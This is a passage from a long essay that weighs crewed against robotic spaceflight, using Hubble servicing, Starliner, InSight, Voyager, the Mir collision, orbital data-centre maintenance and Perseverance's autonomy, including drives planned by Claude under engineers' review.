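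Papers per day is a weak measure of scientific return, as a comparison of the station with Apollo shows. By the end of 2024 the station's crews had spent about 45,000 astronaut-days in orbit, with about one publication for every ten of those days. The 5,000 published studies of lunar samples come to about 200 for each astronaut-day on the Moon. Apollo's rate is about 2,000 times the station's, even though both programmes were crewed, and that gap is wider than the one Crawford found between Apollo and the rovers. Scientists can go on publishing studies of newly returned rock for decades after the crew has left, while most station experiments lead only to papers on their own results.

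Supporters and critics of the station also disagree about how much of the research needed a crew. Steve Swanson, who lived there for five and a half months in 2014, wrote in The Conversation that his crew performed more than 300 experiments. They never touched some, such as a detector that scans the universe for antimatter. They set up others for controllers on Earth to run, carried out some themselves and were the test subjects in the rest. NASA's total of 4,400 publications includes all of these kinds of experiment, so it doesn't measure how much research astronauts made possible.

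Only experiments on human subjects clearly require a crew. NASA describes a recent one in which astronauts wore tight thigh cuffs to test whether this reduces the shift of fluid towards the head in weightlessness. Such research can sometimes serve as cover for other motives. When John Glenn, aged 77, flew on the Shuttle in 1998, NASA said he was going as a medical research subject, but Scientific American's *Robots vs. Humans* judged that the main benefit was publicity.

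Scientists can do some of the other work in uncrewed capsules. The Soviet Union began flying animals in its Bion capsules in 1973, and Russia sent 75 mice into orbit for a month in 2025. The American company Varda Space Industries launched a capsule in 2023 that made crystals of ritonavir, an HIV drug, and landed in Utah the following February. Astronauts' movements can't shake delicate experiments in an uncrewed capsule, and nobody has to prove that the experiments are safe to keep near people.

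The drawback of flying experiments without a crew is that engineers must automate everything beforehand, and nobody can step in when something jams. Swanson wrote that most of his tasks on the station, in science as well as maintenance, ran into problems that needed a human fix. But the designers of that equipment knew someone would be there to fix it. The same experiments might have failed less often if they had been designed to fly alone, though they might also have cost more. Finding out would require flying similar experiments both ways and comparing their failures and costs.

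### What a paper is worth

A count of papers gives the crater curve the same weight as a minor correction to it. Citations, which record how often later papers refer to an earlier one, partly correct for this. *ESA Science Programme Missions* (2024), a survey of the European Space Agency's own and partner missions, reports over a million citations to Hubble papers, 2,474 of which have more than 100 citations each. Cassini, which orbited Saturn, came next among the partner missions with 133 such papers. Mars Express, a European spacecraft that has orbited Mars since 2003, had 1,464 refereed papers and 44,729 citations, or about 31 per paper.

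These figures cast some doubt on Crawford's forecast that robots would never approach Apollo's output, since one modest orbiter already has more than a quarter as many papers as there are studies of lunar samples. Citation counts are also an imperfect measure, because they partly reflect the size of each field and the money available for research in it. Hubble, for example, serves thousands of astronomers, who cite one another, while few people study moon rocks.

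Counts of papers and citations don't measure what robots could have achieved with the same money. No government has tried a robotic programme on the scale of Apollo. The Soviet Union came nearest, but only three of its eleven attempts to bring back lunar soil succeeded. Crawford's count covers only successful missions, so it omits the other eight. A fair budget for a robotic programme would have to include such failures, though later robotic missions have been more reliable, and both of China's lunar sample missions succeeded on the first attempt.

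Apollo's $309 billion would pay for 28 Mars sample-return missions at $11 billion each, and probably more, because later missions could reuse earlier designs. If each returned half a kilogram from a different site, scientists would have 14 kg from 28 sites on Mars, compared with 382 kg from six sites on the Moon. A geologist studying how the Moon formed might prefer the Apollo collection, but a biologist looking for past life would almost certainly choose the Martian samples.

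## Case reports: repairs, rescues and failures in flight

Supporters of crewed flight usually cite the Hubble Space Telescope rather than averages such as papers per day. The $1.5 billion observatory would have been remembered as an embarrassing failure if astronauts had not been able to reach it.

### Five visits to Hubble

The Shuttle carried Hubble into orbit in April 1990, and within two months astronomers knew something was wrong with its pictures. The company that made the main mirror had polished it smoothly but left it too flat at the rim, by about a fiftieth of the width of a human hair. A lens in its measuring device was 1.3 mm out of place, and the company trusted that device over cruder tests that had shown the fault.

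NASA had planned from the start for astronauts to service Hubble, according to the National Research Council's *Assessment of Options for Extending the Life of the Hubble Space Telescope* (2005). Engineers had fitted the telescope with handrails and put its instruments in boxes that a spacewalking astronaut could unbolt and slide out. Nobody could replace the flawed main mirror in orbit, but opticians could make small mirrors with the opposite error. In December 1993 a Shuttle crew installed a set of these mirrors and a new camera with the correction built in, and the pictures became sharp.

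Four more crews followed, and the five visits took 23 spacewalks.

| Visit | Main planned work | Trouble the crew or controllers had to deal with |
|---|---|---|
| December 1993 | Corrective mirrors, camera, solar panels, gyroscopes | A bay door would not close, so the crew pulled it shut with a strap; they also made covers for two sensors from spare insulation |
| February 1997 | Two new instruments | The crew patched torn insulation with materials they had aboard |
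| December 1999 | Six gyroscopes and a computer | Hubble had stopped observing five weeks earlier, when its fourth gyroscope failed |
| March 2002 | Camera, solar panels, power unit | Engineers had never meant anyone to replace the power unit in orbit, and controllers had to switch the whole telescope off |
| May 2009 | Two new instruments, gyroscopes, batteries | The crew repaired two broken instruments that nobody had designed for repair in space |

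On the last visit, Michael Massimino had to open one of those broken instruments, a spectrograph, which splits light to show what it comes from. Its cover had 111 small screws, and a handrail blocked access to it. One of the rail's bolts had stripped, so engineers on Earth used a model to work out how hard he would have to pull to snap the bolt, and Massimino tore the rail off by hand.

The visits, which came every few years, also improved the telescope, though its mirror stayed the same. The National Research Council reported that by 2004 Hubble was producing calibrated data 33 times as fast as at launch.

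### Astronauts or a robot

In January 2004, less than a year after the loss of Columbia, NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, cancelled the fifth servicing visit to Hubble because of the risk to the crew. Scientists and the public objected. In March O'Keefe told Hubble's engineers to find out whether a robot could do the work, and a National Research Council committee then compared the robotic and crewed options.

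The committee estimated that the robot had about an 80 percent chance of failing to give Hubble at least three more years of science, compared with about 30 percent for astronauts. No spacecraft had docked the way the robot would need to, either by itself or under delayed control from Earth. NASA had allowed 39 months to develop the robot, and the committee called the chance of success in that time remote. It expected Hubble's gyroscopes to fail in 2007 and the robot to arrive in early 2010, which would have stopped observations for 29 months. It also worried that something else might break in the meantime that a robot built for a fixed list of repairs couldn't fix.

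On safety, the committee pointed out that NASA already planned 25 to 30 more Shuttle flights to the Space Station, and judged that a flight to Hubble was hardly more dangerous than one of those. This argument would have persuaded anyone who accepted the station flights, but it did not show that either kind of flight was worth the risk. Going roughly by the committee's figures, if the Shuttle kept losing one flight in 68, a hundred visits by crews of seven would kill about ten astronauts and save about fifty more telescopes than a hundred robots would. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the value of a telescope and a life, and the committee simply judged that the visit was worth it.

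O'Keefe's successor, Michael Griffin, reinstated the visit in 2006, and later events supported the committee's fear of unforeseen faults. Hubble's main camera failed in January 2007. In September 2008, about two weeks before the planned launch, a unit that prepares the instruments' data for transmission also failed. NASA postponed the flight to May 2009 and added a replacement unit to the cargo. The crew installed it and got most of the camera working again. A robot built to the 2005 plan probably could not have done either. But the committee was too pessimistic about the gyroscopes. Hubble was still observing in 2009, so waiting for a robot would have lost less observing time than the committee feared.

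The committee hoped that a repaired Hubble would work for another four or five years. It has now worked for more than seventeen.

### The price of a repaired telescope

The five Shuttle visits to Hubble cost about $10 billion in 2025 dollars at the average price of a Shuttle flight, or about $7 billion at the lower figure that government auditors gave in 2001. Another Hubble at the original price would have cost about $3.7 billion, plus the launch. So Goldsmith and Rees were right that the visits cost more than a replacement.

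But without the servicing visits, Hubble's images would have been blurred from 1990, and the telescope would have stopped working in 1999. Keeping a telescope like it in orbit until today would probably have taken at least two replacements, each with new instruments. Two would have cost about $8 billion including launches, so servicing and replacing cost roughly the same, and which is cheaper depends on how one prices a Shuttle flight.

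Considered individually, the decisions favoured the astronauts more clearly. One flight cost $1.4 billion to $2 billion in 2025 dollars, about half the price of a new telescope. In 2004 the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the US government, estimated that a Shuttle visit, a robotic visit and a new satellite for the instruments already built would fall in the same cost range. It expected the new satellite to leave astronomers waiting two to seven years.

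Designing a telescope for astronauts also had drawbacks beyond the price of the visits. Hubble had to stay in low orbit, where Earth blocks its view of most targets about half the time. It also had to wait for the Shuttle, so the Challenger accident kept it on the ground for years, at about $6 million a month. In 2009 NASA kept a second Shuttle on another launch pad, ready for a rescue, because a damaged Shuttle could not have flown from Hubble to the Space Station.

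No crew has visited since then, because the Shuttle retired in 2011. Howell (2026) reported in November, in *NASA asks industry for ideas about saving Hubble Space Telescope*, that Hubble is healthy but the thin upper atmosphere is dragging it down. On 29 October, NASA (2026) asked companies how they could service it. The agency had turned down a servicing mission in 2024, according to Wicho (2026) in *La NASA vuelve a poner sobre la mesa considerar una nueva misión*. Jared Isaacman, who now runs NASA, had proposed that mission.

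Robots have a mixed record in servicing spacecraft. Ground controllers use a robot to replace equipment outside the International Space Station, and commercial craft have docked with ageing satellites and steered them for years. However, *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) reports that NASA cancelled OSAM-1, a robotic spacecraft meant to service a satellite that was not designed for servicing, after technical problems, delays and rising costs.

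In 2026 Katalyst Space tried to save Swift, a smaller NASA telescope that was also losing height. Its robot, LINK, was to grip Swift and push it higher. In August NASA and Katalyst gave up the attempt because LINK could not control its orientation properly (Low 2026, *NASA Updates Next Steps for Commercial Swift Boost Mission*). They had prepared the rescue in a hurry, starting only a year earlier, when solar activity made Swift sink faster than expected (Smith 2026, *Swift Rescue Mission May Not Have Succeeded, But No Regrets*).

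NASA paid Katalyst about $30 million for the attempt. For the price of one average Shuttle flight, it could have made more than sixty such attempts, with no lives at stake. A robot can therefore fail often and still be the sensible choice for simple jobs. The price ratio overstates the advantage of robots, though, because pushing a telescope is much easier than rebuilding a spectrograph.

### Starliner

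In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule carried its first crew, commander Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, towards the Space Station. During the approach the capsule's software shut down five of the small thrusters that steer it. Starliner could no longer move forward and had poor control over where it pointed, according to The Space Review's *We failed them*, which quotes the investigation NASA published in February 2026.

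Wilmore was flying by hand at the time. Boeing's *CFT Commander Rates Starliner Handling of Manual Flying Tests* (2024) describes about an hour of manual control that day as part of the flight's tests and quotes his praise for how precisely the capsule flew. According to New Space Economy, the failures forced the crew to fly manually. Both accounts may be true if Wilmore began a planned test and then had to keep going. Ground controllers recovered four of the five thrusters with short test firings, and the capsule then completed the docking automatically.

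Advocates of crewed flight can cite much in NASA's findings. The investigators approved of the decision to dock, because backing away or going straight home might have made the thrusters worse and put the crew in more danger. They also found that the manual flying had not caused the shutdowns, according to SpaceQ (2026). Barber (2025) reported that Wilmore valued a backup mode that lets the pilot fire the thrusters directly.

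Starliner's first test flight, in 2019, carried no crew. According to Aerospace America, a coding error made the capsule fire its thrusters at the wrong time, and it used so much fuel that it could not reach the International Space Station. Controllers also had trouble communicating with it. Astronauts training for the next flight said that a crew could have taken over.

Supporters of robots can cite the same investigation. Starliner's second test, in 2022, also flew without a crew and reached the station even though three thrusters failed. In 2024, people on the ground got the thrusters working. Starliner returned to Earth with nobody aboard that September, after 93 days in orbit. Ken Bowersox, a senior NASA official, explained that the agency did not know how long the thrusters would last on the way back, according to The Space Review.

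NASA's decision to return Starliner without Wilmore and Williams proved wise. On the way down, a thruster on the crew module failed, which left only one working thruster for one direction of control. The investigators concluded that if that one had failed too, a crew would have died. The last thruster worked and Starliner landed safely, but that one success doesn't show that the astronauts could have safely ridden in it.

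Most of the problems the flight later caused NASA also came from having people to protect. Wilmore and Williams spent more than nine months in orbit instead of the planned eight to fourteen days, and the next crew launched with two empty seats to bring them home. If the capsule had been empty in June, controllers could have let it drift away from the station and experimented with its thrusters for weeks. The pilot's skill mattered because the pilot was aboard and had to be saved, and because the vehicle was built to carry people.

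NASA classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, because of the loss of control and the financial damage. To test the repairs without risking a crew, it plans to fly the next Starliner uncrewed in December or January, according to CBS News' *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight* (2026). No astronauts will fly on one until 2028, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026).

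### A stuck probe and a distant computer

NASA's InSight lander reached Mars in November 2018 with a German heat probe nicknamed the mole, a spike about 40 cm long with a hammer inside. It was meant to hammer itself up to five metres into the ground and measure the heat flowing out of the planet. It stopped after about 35 cm. The mole needed loose soil to fall in around it and grip its sides, but the soil clumped and left a hole, so the mole bounced in place.

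Engineers spent almost two years trying to free the mole. They practised with copies on Earth, then used the scoop on the lander's arm to press on the soil, on the mole's side and finally on its top. In January 2021 they tried 500 more hammer strokes and gave up, with the top of the mole just below the surface. The arm could not lift the mole out and start again somewhere else, which a person could have done in minutes.

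Astronauts have had trouble with this kind of experiment too. On Apollo 15, David Scott's drill stuck in the packed lunar soil, and he got his heat probes only about half as deep as planned. On Apollo 16, John Young caught his foot in a cable and tore it loose, ending the heat experiment before it could start. Only the Apollo 17 experiment worked as intended. InSight cost about $1 billion, and nobody would spend at least $100 billion to send someone to Mars just to move its heat probe.

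Voyager 1 was much farther away when it broke down, but its fault was easier to fix. NASA launched the probe in 1977. In November 2023, when it was about 24 billion km from Earth, it began sending unreadable data. A radio signal took 22.5 hours to reach it, so engineers had to wait almost two days for the response to each command.

Engineers sent Voyager 1 a command that made one of its computers transmit its memory contents. They compared these with an older copy and found that about 3 percent of the memory was corrupt, probably because a single chip had failed. No other part of the memory had enough free space for all the lost code, so they cut the code into pieces, stored the pieces in different places and corrected the instructions that linked them. By June 2024 all four working instruments were returning data again.

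Voyager's engineers could make this repair because the fault was in something they could rewrite by radio. InSight's team had a shorter delay and a robotic arm, but they needed a good grip on a piece of metal. The kind of fault matters more than distance in deciding whether people must be present.

### The collision at Mir

Crews can also cause failures. On 25 June 1997 Vasily Tsibliyev, the commander of the Russian space station Mir, was steering an uncrewed cargo ship towards the station with hand controls and a television screen. The Russian space agency wanted to know whether crews could dock cargo ships this way, because the automatic docking equipment came from Ukraine and had become expensive. In a similar test in March, the ship had missed the station.

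This time the ship struck a solar panel and the hull of a laboratory module called Spektr, and air began to leak out. Tsibliyev had been steering from very close by, with almost no delay, but he had poor information. Controllers had turned off the docking radar because they suspected it was spoiling the television picture, and the picture showed the station against clouds, which made speed hard to judge. His crewmates were looking for the ship through the windows and saw it too late.

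The crew then saved the station. Aleksandr Lazutkin and the American astronaut Michael Foale cut the cables that ran through Spektr's hatch and sealed the hatch. Mir lost about half its power and began to tumble. Foale held his thumb up to a window and timed the stars passing behind it to work out how fast the station was turning, which helped controllers stop the spin.

The episode shows both the resourcefulness of astronauts and the risks of manual control, but the rescue can't count as a gain from having a crew, because the crew's own test caused the emergency. Managers on the ground share the blame with Tsibliyev, since they ordered the test and took away the instrument that would have shown him his speed.

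### Robots for data centres in orbit

The most detailed recent attempt to work out when a repair crew is worth its cost concerns megawatt-class data centers in orbit, which don't exist yet. In *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), Slava Turyshev assumed there was already a good reason to build them and asked who should maintain them. Turyshev is a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds the agency's Mars rovers.

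Turyshev's basic unit is a cluster that delivers one megawatt of computing power from about 200 replaceable cartridges. Parts would break about 70 times a year, and another 323 to 349 would be replaced before they broke, mostly because they had become obsolete. He assigned all of these roughly 400 jobs a year to robots, which would need 560 to 700 working hours.

People would handle only the jobs that defeated the robots, and Turyshev wanted those to be no more than about one in a thousand. He estimated the human work needed for each megawatt as:

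jobs per year × share that defeat the robots × hours to fix each one + planned human work

His middle values give 400 × 0.001 × 12 + 30, or about 35 hours a year. A resident crew of four to six could supply 6,000 to 10,000 hours, so maintenance would fill their time only at around 230 megawatts.

The crew would also have to save enough money to cover its cost. Turyshev assumed that the crew would cost $800 million a year, that a megawatt of computing was worth $100 million a year, and that faster repairs would keep an extra 1 percent of the machines running. Those repairs would be worth $1 million per megawatt a year, and he added $0.5 million for other savings. The crew would then break even at 800 ÷ 1.5, or about 533 megawatts. Other plausible values put the break-even point between about 100 and 5,000 megawatts.

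| Human support | What it adds in orbit | Size at which it could pay |
|---|---|---|
| A single visit after a serious fault | 1 to 5 tonnes of docking and access equipment | Tens of megawatts |
| Regular visits of 30 to 90 days | A module of 20 to 50 tonnes | Tens to hundreds of megawatts |
| A resident crew | 60 to 130 tonnes, and 10 to 30 tonnes of supplies a year | Several hundred megawatts or more |

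*Robots, Not Astronauts, Will Have to Fix Space Data Centers* (Tomaswick, 2026) makes a bolder claim than the Turyshev paper it summarizes. Turyshev would still use people for faults that match no known pattern, bent latches, puzzling leaks and stuck robots, and he wanted even the first cluster to have docking targets and handrails so that a crew could come later.

The numbers are weaker than the method. Turyshev presented them as tests of how the answer changes with the assumptions, not as forecasts. In the middle case, only about 5 of the 35 human hours go to faults the robots could not resolve. The other 30 are planned work that he assumed people would do, so the point at which a crew has enough to do depends mostly on that assumption. Nor has anyone shown that robots can be so reliable. He calculated that showing a failure rate below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 consecutive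 jobs without a failure. One cluster would need more than seven years to complete them.

### When a visit pays

Turyshev's rule for a single visit also works for Hubble. A visit is worth making if it costs less than the value of the output it restores sooner and the equipment it saves, plus the price of any replacement it makes unnecessary. In 2009 a flight costing up to $2 billion saved a telescope that would have cost about $4 billion to replace, and astronomers did not have to wait years for a new one. The calculation leaves out the danger to the crew, which has to be weighed separately.

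Hubble was unusually well suited to repair by astronauts. It was expensive enough to be worth saving, and it orbited a few hundred kilometres up, within the Shuttle's reach. Its designers had included handholds and parts that astronauts could unbolt. Nobody had foreseen the mirror flaw or the camera failure, so no engineer had built a machine to fix them. Swift was probably too cheap to justify sending a crew, and InSight was too far away. Voyager did not need hands-on repair.

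NASA had more than three years to design the corrective mirrors installed on Hubble in 1993, and the crew rehearsed the installation many times underwater, so it matters less than it seems that the flaw was unforeseen. Much of that visit was planned work in an awkward place, which a good enough robot might eventually do. The torn insulation and the stripped bolt are better evidence for human presence, because the crews found them in orbit and had to deal with them within hours.

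### Which cases people remember

Case reports can show that something is possible and often explain why it happened, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens, because people choose which cases to tell. Apart from Hubble, Shuttle crews repaired or retrieved only about half a dozen satellites in 135 flights, while many others failed with nobody near enough to help. Few people remember that astronauts tried and failed to switch on a dead communications satellite in April 1985, using a home-made tool like a fly swatter, or that a second crew fixed it that August.

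Case reports also leave out quiet successes. A robot that works for fifteen years without needing a repair gives no one a repair to report, and a small mistake that a crew corrects may go unreported too. The collision at Mir, by contrast, is famous because it almost killed three people.

In April 1970 an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 when James Lovell, Jack Swigert and Fred Haise were about 320,000 km from Earth. They moved into the lunar lander, which had its own oxygen and power, and used its engine to get home. Engineers in Houston designed an adapter from plastic bags, cardboard and tape to fit the capsule's square air filters to the lander's round openings, and the crew built it from instructions read over the radio.

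The Apollo 13 rescue was superb work, but it was necessary only because three people were aboard. If a robotic craft had suffered the same explosion, it would have been a total loss and nobody would have needed to save it. The tank that exploded carried oxygen for the crew to breathe, as well as for the fuel cells that made their electricity and water. Apollo 13 counts as a drawback of sending people, however well those people behaved. One of the flight's few successful experiments needed no astronauts. The rocket's empty upper stage crashed into the Moon as planned, and the seismometer that Apollo 12 had left there recorded the impact.

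The Skylab space station is harder to classify. It lost a heat shield and a solar panel during launch in May 1973, and another panel jammed. The first crew put up a sunshade, cut the jammed panel free and made the station usable for the rest of that year. Like the Hubble crews, they saved a very expensive asset from a fault nobody had foreseen. But Skylab was there to house astronauts, so the value of the repair depends on the value of the station. Hubble's repair doesn't raise that question, because astronomers wanted the telescope whether or not anyone ever visited it.

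## Operating records: which jobs machines have taken over

Hubble and Skylab needed repair crews because nobody had built a machine to fix those faults. Planned work that crews repeat many times is easier to automate, and engineers have been doing so since the 1960s. They rarely waited for a machine that could do what an astronaut does.

### Film, spying and docking

In 1952 the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun described in Collier's magazine a space station with a telescope floating nearby. The crew would point it by remote control, but someone in a spacesuit would have to go out and change the film. Astronauts did this on Skylab in 1973 and 1974. They went on spacewalks to collect exposed film from the solar telescopes and took it home, because film held far more detail than the television cameras of the time could send by radio.

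Astronauts no longer had to change film once electronic detectors replaced it. In 1969 Willard Boyle and George Smith of Bell Laboratories invented the charge-coupled device, a chip that turns light into electric charge, which a computer can read as numbers and a radio can transmit. Astronomers had considered film for Hubble, but radiation in orbit would have fogged it, and the telescope flew with electronic detectors. The five crews that visited Hubble therefore had no film to change, and nobody had to build a robot to change it.

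The US Air Force wanted people in orbit for reconnaissance. It had hired Boeing to build Dyna-Soar, a small winged spaceplane for one pilot, but Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, cancelled the project in December 1963, after the government had spent about $400 million. The same day, he announced the Manned Orbiting Laboratory, in which two officers would spend thirty days operating a large secret camera. They would look ahead through a spotting telescope, skip targets under cloud and turn the camera towards anything unusual.

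Uncrewed satellites were already doing much of this work. From August 1960, Corona satellites photographed the Soviet Union and dropped their film in capsules, which aircraft caught in mid-air over the Pacific. The satellites wasted film on clouds, but they needed no cabin, air or food. President Nixon's administration cancelled the laboratory in June 1969, after the government had spent about $1.5 billion and before any crew had flown. The Vietnam War was straining the budget, and a new uncrewed satellite was nearly ready. From December 1976, American spy satellites could send their pictures by radio instead of returning film.

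Between 1974 and 1977, three Soviet crews carried out reconnaissance from two military stations, Salyut 3 and Salyut 5. The defence ministry gave up on using crews for this soon afterwards, reportedly because they spent so much time maintaining the stations that automatic satellites were better value.

The Soviet Union and the United States took different approaches to docking, in which two spacecraft join in orbit. Neil Armstrong made the first docking by hand in March 1966. In October 1967 two empty Soviet craft docked automatically, using radio signals to measure their distance and closing speed. Soviet and then Russian cargo ships have docked that way since 1978, while American astronauts went on docking by hand until the Shuttle retired in 2011. NASA had the technology to automate docking but little reason to, because its docking spacecraft nearly always had a pilot aboard. In December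 2020 China's Chang'e 5 docked by itself in orbit around the Moon to hand over its samples, a job that Ronald Evans had done by hand on Apollo 17.

Crews are still useful as a backup for automatic systems. In September 1994 the cosmonaut Yuri Malenchenko steered a cargo ship to Mir by remote control after two automatic attempts had failed. But the ship was bringing supplies for a crew, so without people aboard Mir there would have been little need for the delivery.

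Engineers made these changes without building a machine with an astronaut's judgement. They got rid of the film, accepted some wasted pictures, or gave the spacecraft a way to measure distance. Surveys like Garvin's, which rate people and machines on the same skills, don't capture this kind of change. Policy can also shift a job to machines without any new invention, as when the United States put most of its satellites back on uncrewed rockets after Challenger. Repair has been harder to hand over to machines, as the failed attempt to rescue Swift showed.

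### A rover's day

The team running Perseverance normally sends it commands once per Martian day, early in the morning, when Earth is in its sky. *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2024) describes how this schedule limits the rover's work after a drive. Scientists can't choose rocks at the new location until pictures of it reach Earth, and their choices usually go out the next morning. Without software to choose its own targets, the rover would have nothing to aim at for the rest of the day.

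People on Earth mark points for the Perseverance rover to pass through and areas to avoid, and the rover plans the path between those points. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026), it photographs the ground ahead and ranks about 1,700 possible paths over the next 6 metres or so by travel time and roughness. Its main computer is about as powerful as a home computer from the late 1990s, so it runs a slow collision check on only the best few. Perseverance can usually keep moving while it calculates a path, whereas Curiosity had to stop.

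IEEE Spectrum puts autonomous driving at 6.2 percent of Curiosity's distance and about 90 percent of Perseverance's. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) repeats the 90 percent figure, but it also reports that the rover steered itself around hazards for only 75 percent of the 42 km it had driven by December 2025 and followed a path sent from Earth for 23 percent. The 90 percent figure probably includes ground that the software assessed without steering, since *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) counts the distance the software "evaluated". Even 75 percent comes to nearly 32 km, compared with 2.4 km of autonomous driving by Opportunity in fourteen years.

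Perseverance crossed a boulder field half a kilometre wide in about a third of the time earlier rovers would have needed, according to *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars*, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In spring 2022 the rover covered about 5 km in 24 days of driving. But Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues (2023) explain in *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* that the team kept science to a minimum during that period, so the distance is a poor measure of how much anyone learned.

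The software has worked poorly on ground its designers did not expect. For two months in spring 2024 the rover could not steer itself, because the slopes were steeper than its 16-degree limit or the rocks too crowded, and engineers later loosened the settings. That autumn it reached ground with so few visible features that the software, which measures progress by tracking features in pictures, failed to do so 34 times in 75 metres, accounting for 42 percent of all such failures in the mission. The drivers knew from the rover's design that it could free itself even after spinning its wheels for 20 metres, so they switched off the usual alarm and had it check its progress only every 20 metres.

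Perseverance also chooses targets for its laser, which vaporises a speck of rock so that an instrument can measure its chemistry from the flash. The software, AEGIS, outlines the rocks in a picture, ranks the rocks by features such as size, shape and brightness, and aims at the best. In its first year on Curiosity, it hit the kind of material scientists wanted more than 93 percent of the time, against about 24 percent expected from aiming blind, according to JPL. Curiosity's daily average rose from 255 laser shots to 311. During one 83-day stretch of Perseverance's mission, Francis and colleagues report, the rover's laser measured 112 targets, half chosen by people and half by the software.

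These results show that AEGIS chooses targets better than blind aiming does, but not that it chooses as well as a geologist. Scientists also decide beforehand what it should prefer, which on Perseverance is normally pale bedrock. It would probably have passed over the orange soil that Harrison Schmitt found, which didn't have the outline of a rock and which nobody had listed as something to look for. It can also make simple mistakes. When one drive ended with the Sun in the camera's view, the software rejected every rock it found.

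The rover's newest routine decision is when to do each task. Planners on Earth used to give each task a fixed start time and a generous time allowance, so the rover often sat idle with its motors already warm. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) describes the software that has scheduled the rover's tasks since October 2023. It reschedules when a task fails or finishes early, when the rover wakes from sleep, and at regular intervals. It also decides when to run the heaters and when the rover should sleep to save power. By September 2025 it had carried out 384 plans over 656 Martian days, rescheduling about 16 times a day.

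The gain was useful but modest. Optional tasks, which run only if time and energy are left over, added about 7.7 percent to the planned work by Chien's informal count. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports an overall rise in scientific productivity of more than 10 percent. In *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) also present the planner as a way to waste less time and energy. Chien lists the sample from the spotted mudstone among the discoveries made under the planner's control, but scientists on Earth chose the rock and the planner only scheduled the rover's day.

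Since February 2026, Perseverance has also been able to determine its own position. Its position estimate becomes less accurate as it drives, and people used to correct it by matching the rover's pictures to a map made from orbit. The rover now does the matching itself, on a commercial chip that NASA had sent to communicate with the small helicopter Ingenuity. Radiation or age has damaged some of the chip's memory, so the rover repeats the calculation and accepts a position only if two answers agree. On its first full run, one attempt failed and the next two matched.

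| Decision | Who makes it on Perseverance |
|---|---|
| Where to explore and which rocks to drill | Scientists on Earth |
| The broad route and the areas to avoid | Drivers on Earth |
| The path around rocks | The rover, for about three quarters of the distance |
| Laser targets before a drive | Scientists on Earth |
| Laser targets after a drive | Usually the rover, by rules that scientists set |
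| When each task runs, and when to heat and sleep | The rover, within limits from Earth |
| Its position on the map | People until 2026, and now sometimes the rover |

### The drives Claude planned

In December 2025 an AI model took over part of the second job in the table, drawing up the route. Engineers at JPL used Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, to plan Perseverance's drives of 8 and 10 December. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), Claude received detailed pictures from a spacecraft orbiting Mars, along with data on the slope of the ground. It identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with points for the rover to pass through. The engineers then ran the commands through a simulated copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending them to Mars.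 Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second.

Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how the planning worked. The engineers first gave Claude data and know-how from years of driving rovers. Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own draft, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. The drivers made only minor changes when they reviewed the result. They divided the route more finely at one narrow corridor, where ground-level images showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly.

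The corridor matters because Claude had not seen those ground pictures. JPL says the AI worked from the same imagery as human planners, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account. JPL also says the route was planned without human route planners, although people supplied the method, checked the commands and altered the path. The test shows that a general-purpose model can draft a usable route from orbital pictures. It included only two drives and no human plan for the same ground, so it can't show whether the routes were better or safer than a human driver's.

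Anthropic reports the engineers' estimate that this method would cut route-planning time in half. The estimate concerns the company's own product, but it comes from people who plan routes for a living. Faster planning would let a smaller team keep up, but it wouldn't by itself give the rover more drives, since the rover still gets new commands about once a day.

*Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) presents a system that learns which ground a rover can easily cross by comparing pictures taken before Perseverance crossed it with how the wheels and suspension then behaved. Tests so far have used a rover on Earth, mostly on flat ground with large rocks. NASA (2026) reports that on 11 October Perseverance broke Opportunity's record of 45.16 km for distance driven on another world, in under six years.

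### The people behind the rover

Robotic missions need many people. Maimone and colleagues count up to 60 engineers, not including scientists, in the group that looks after Perseverance's driving, arm and drill. More than 150 staff trained before the scheduling software took over. In January 2025 a wildfire near JPL closed the laboratory, and the mission suspended operations for twelve days, even though the rover already had most of its present autonomy.

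The group also lost 25 members, about half its staff, between late 2024 and the end of 2025 because of layoffs, budget cuts, a change in remote-work rules, and departures for other jobs. Managers replaced only 40 percent of them. During that period, the rover set its one-day distance record, driving 411.7 metres on 19 June 2025 and steering itself for 403 of them. The shortage slowed longer-term work, and the group was still testing some new driving features months after the software had reached Mars. Autonomy may therefore have done more to protect daily driving than the work of improving the rover.

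People on Earth can also improvise with a robot's tools. In February 2025 scientists wanted to examine the powder around a hole the rover had drilled, but the powder lay in a small, steep cone and the instrument needed a surface flat to within about half a millimetre. Engineers pressed the powder flat with a plate on the rover's arm, about 8 cm across, that detects contact with the ground. They took the measurement six days after drilling, whereas an astronaut could have flattened the pile with a trowel in seconds.

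The practical choice is therefore where to put the people. On a robotic mission they work from an office in California, where they can't touch anything and can usually send commands only once a day, but they need no life support and a large team can work in shifts. The Planetary Report, the Planetary Society's magazine, states that every active space mission relies on human control, which costs money and rules out jobs that need quick, complicated decisions, such as flying a drone through a Martian cave. An essay in The Space Review asks what happens to the public's bond with rovers once they no longer need people to guide them.

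### Steering from orbit

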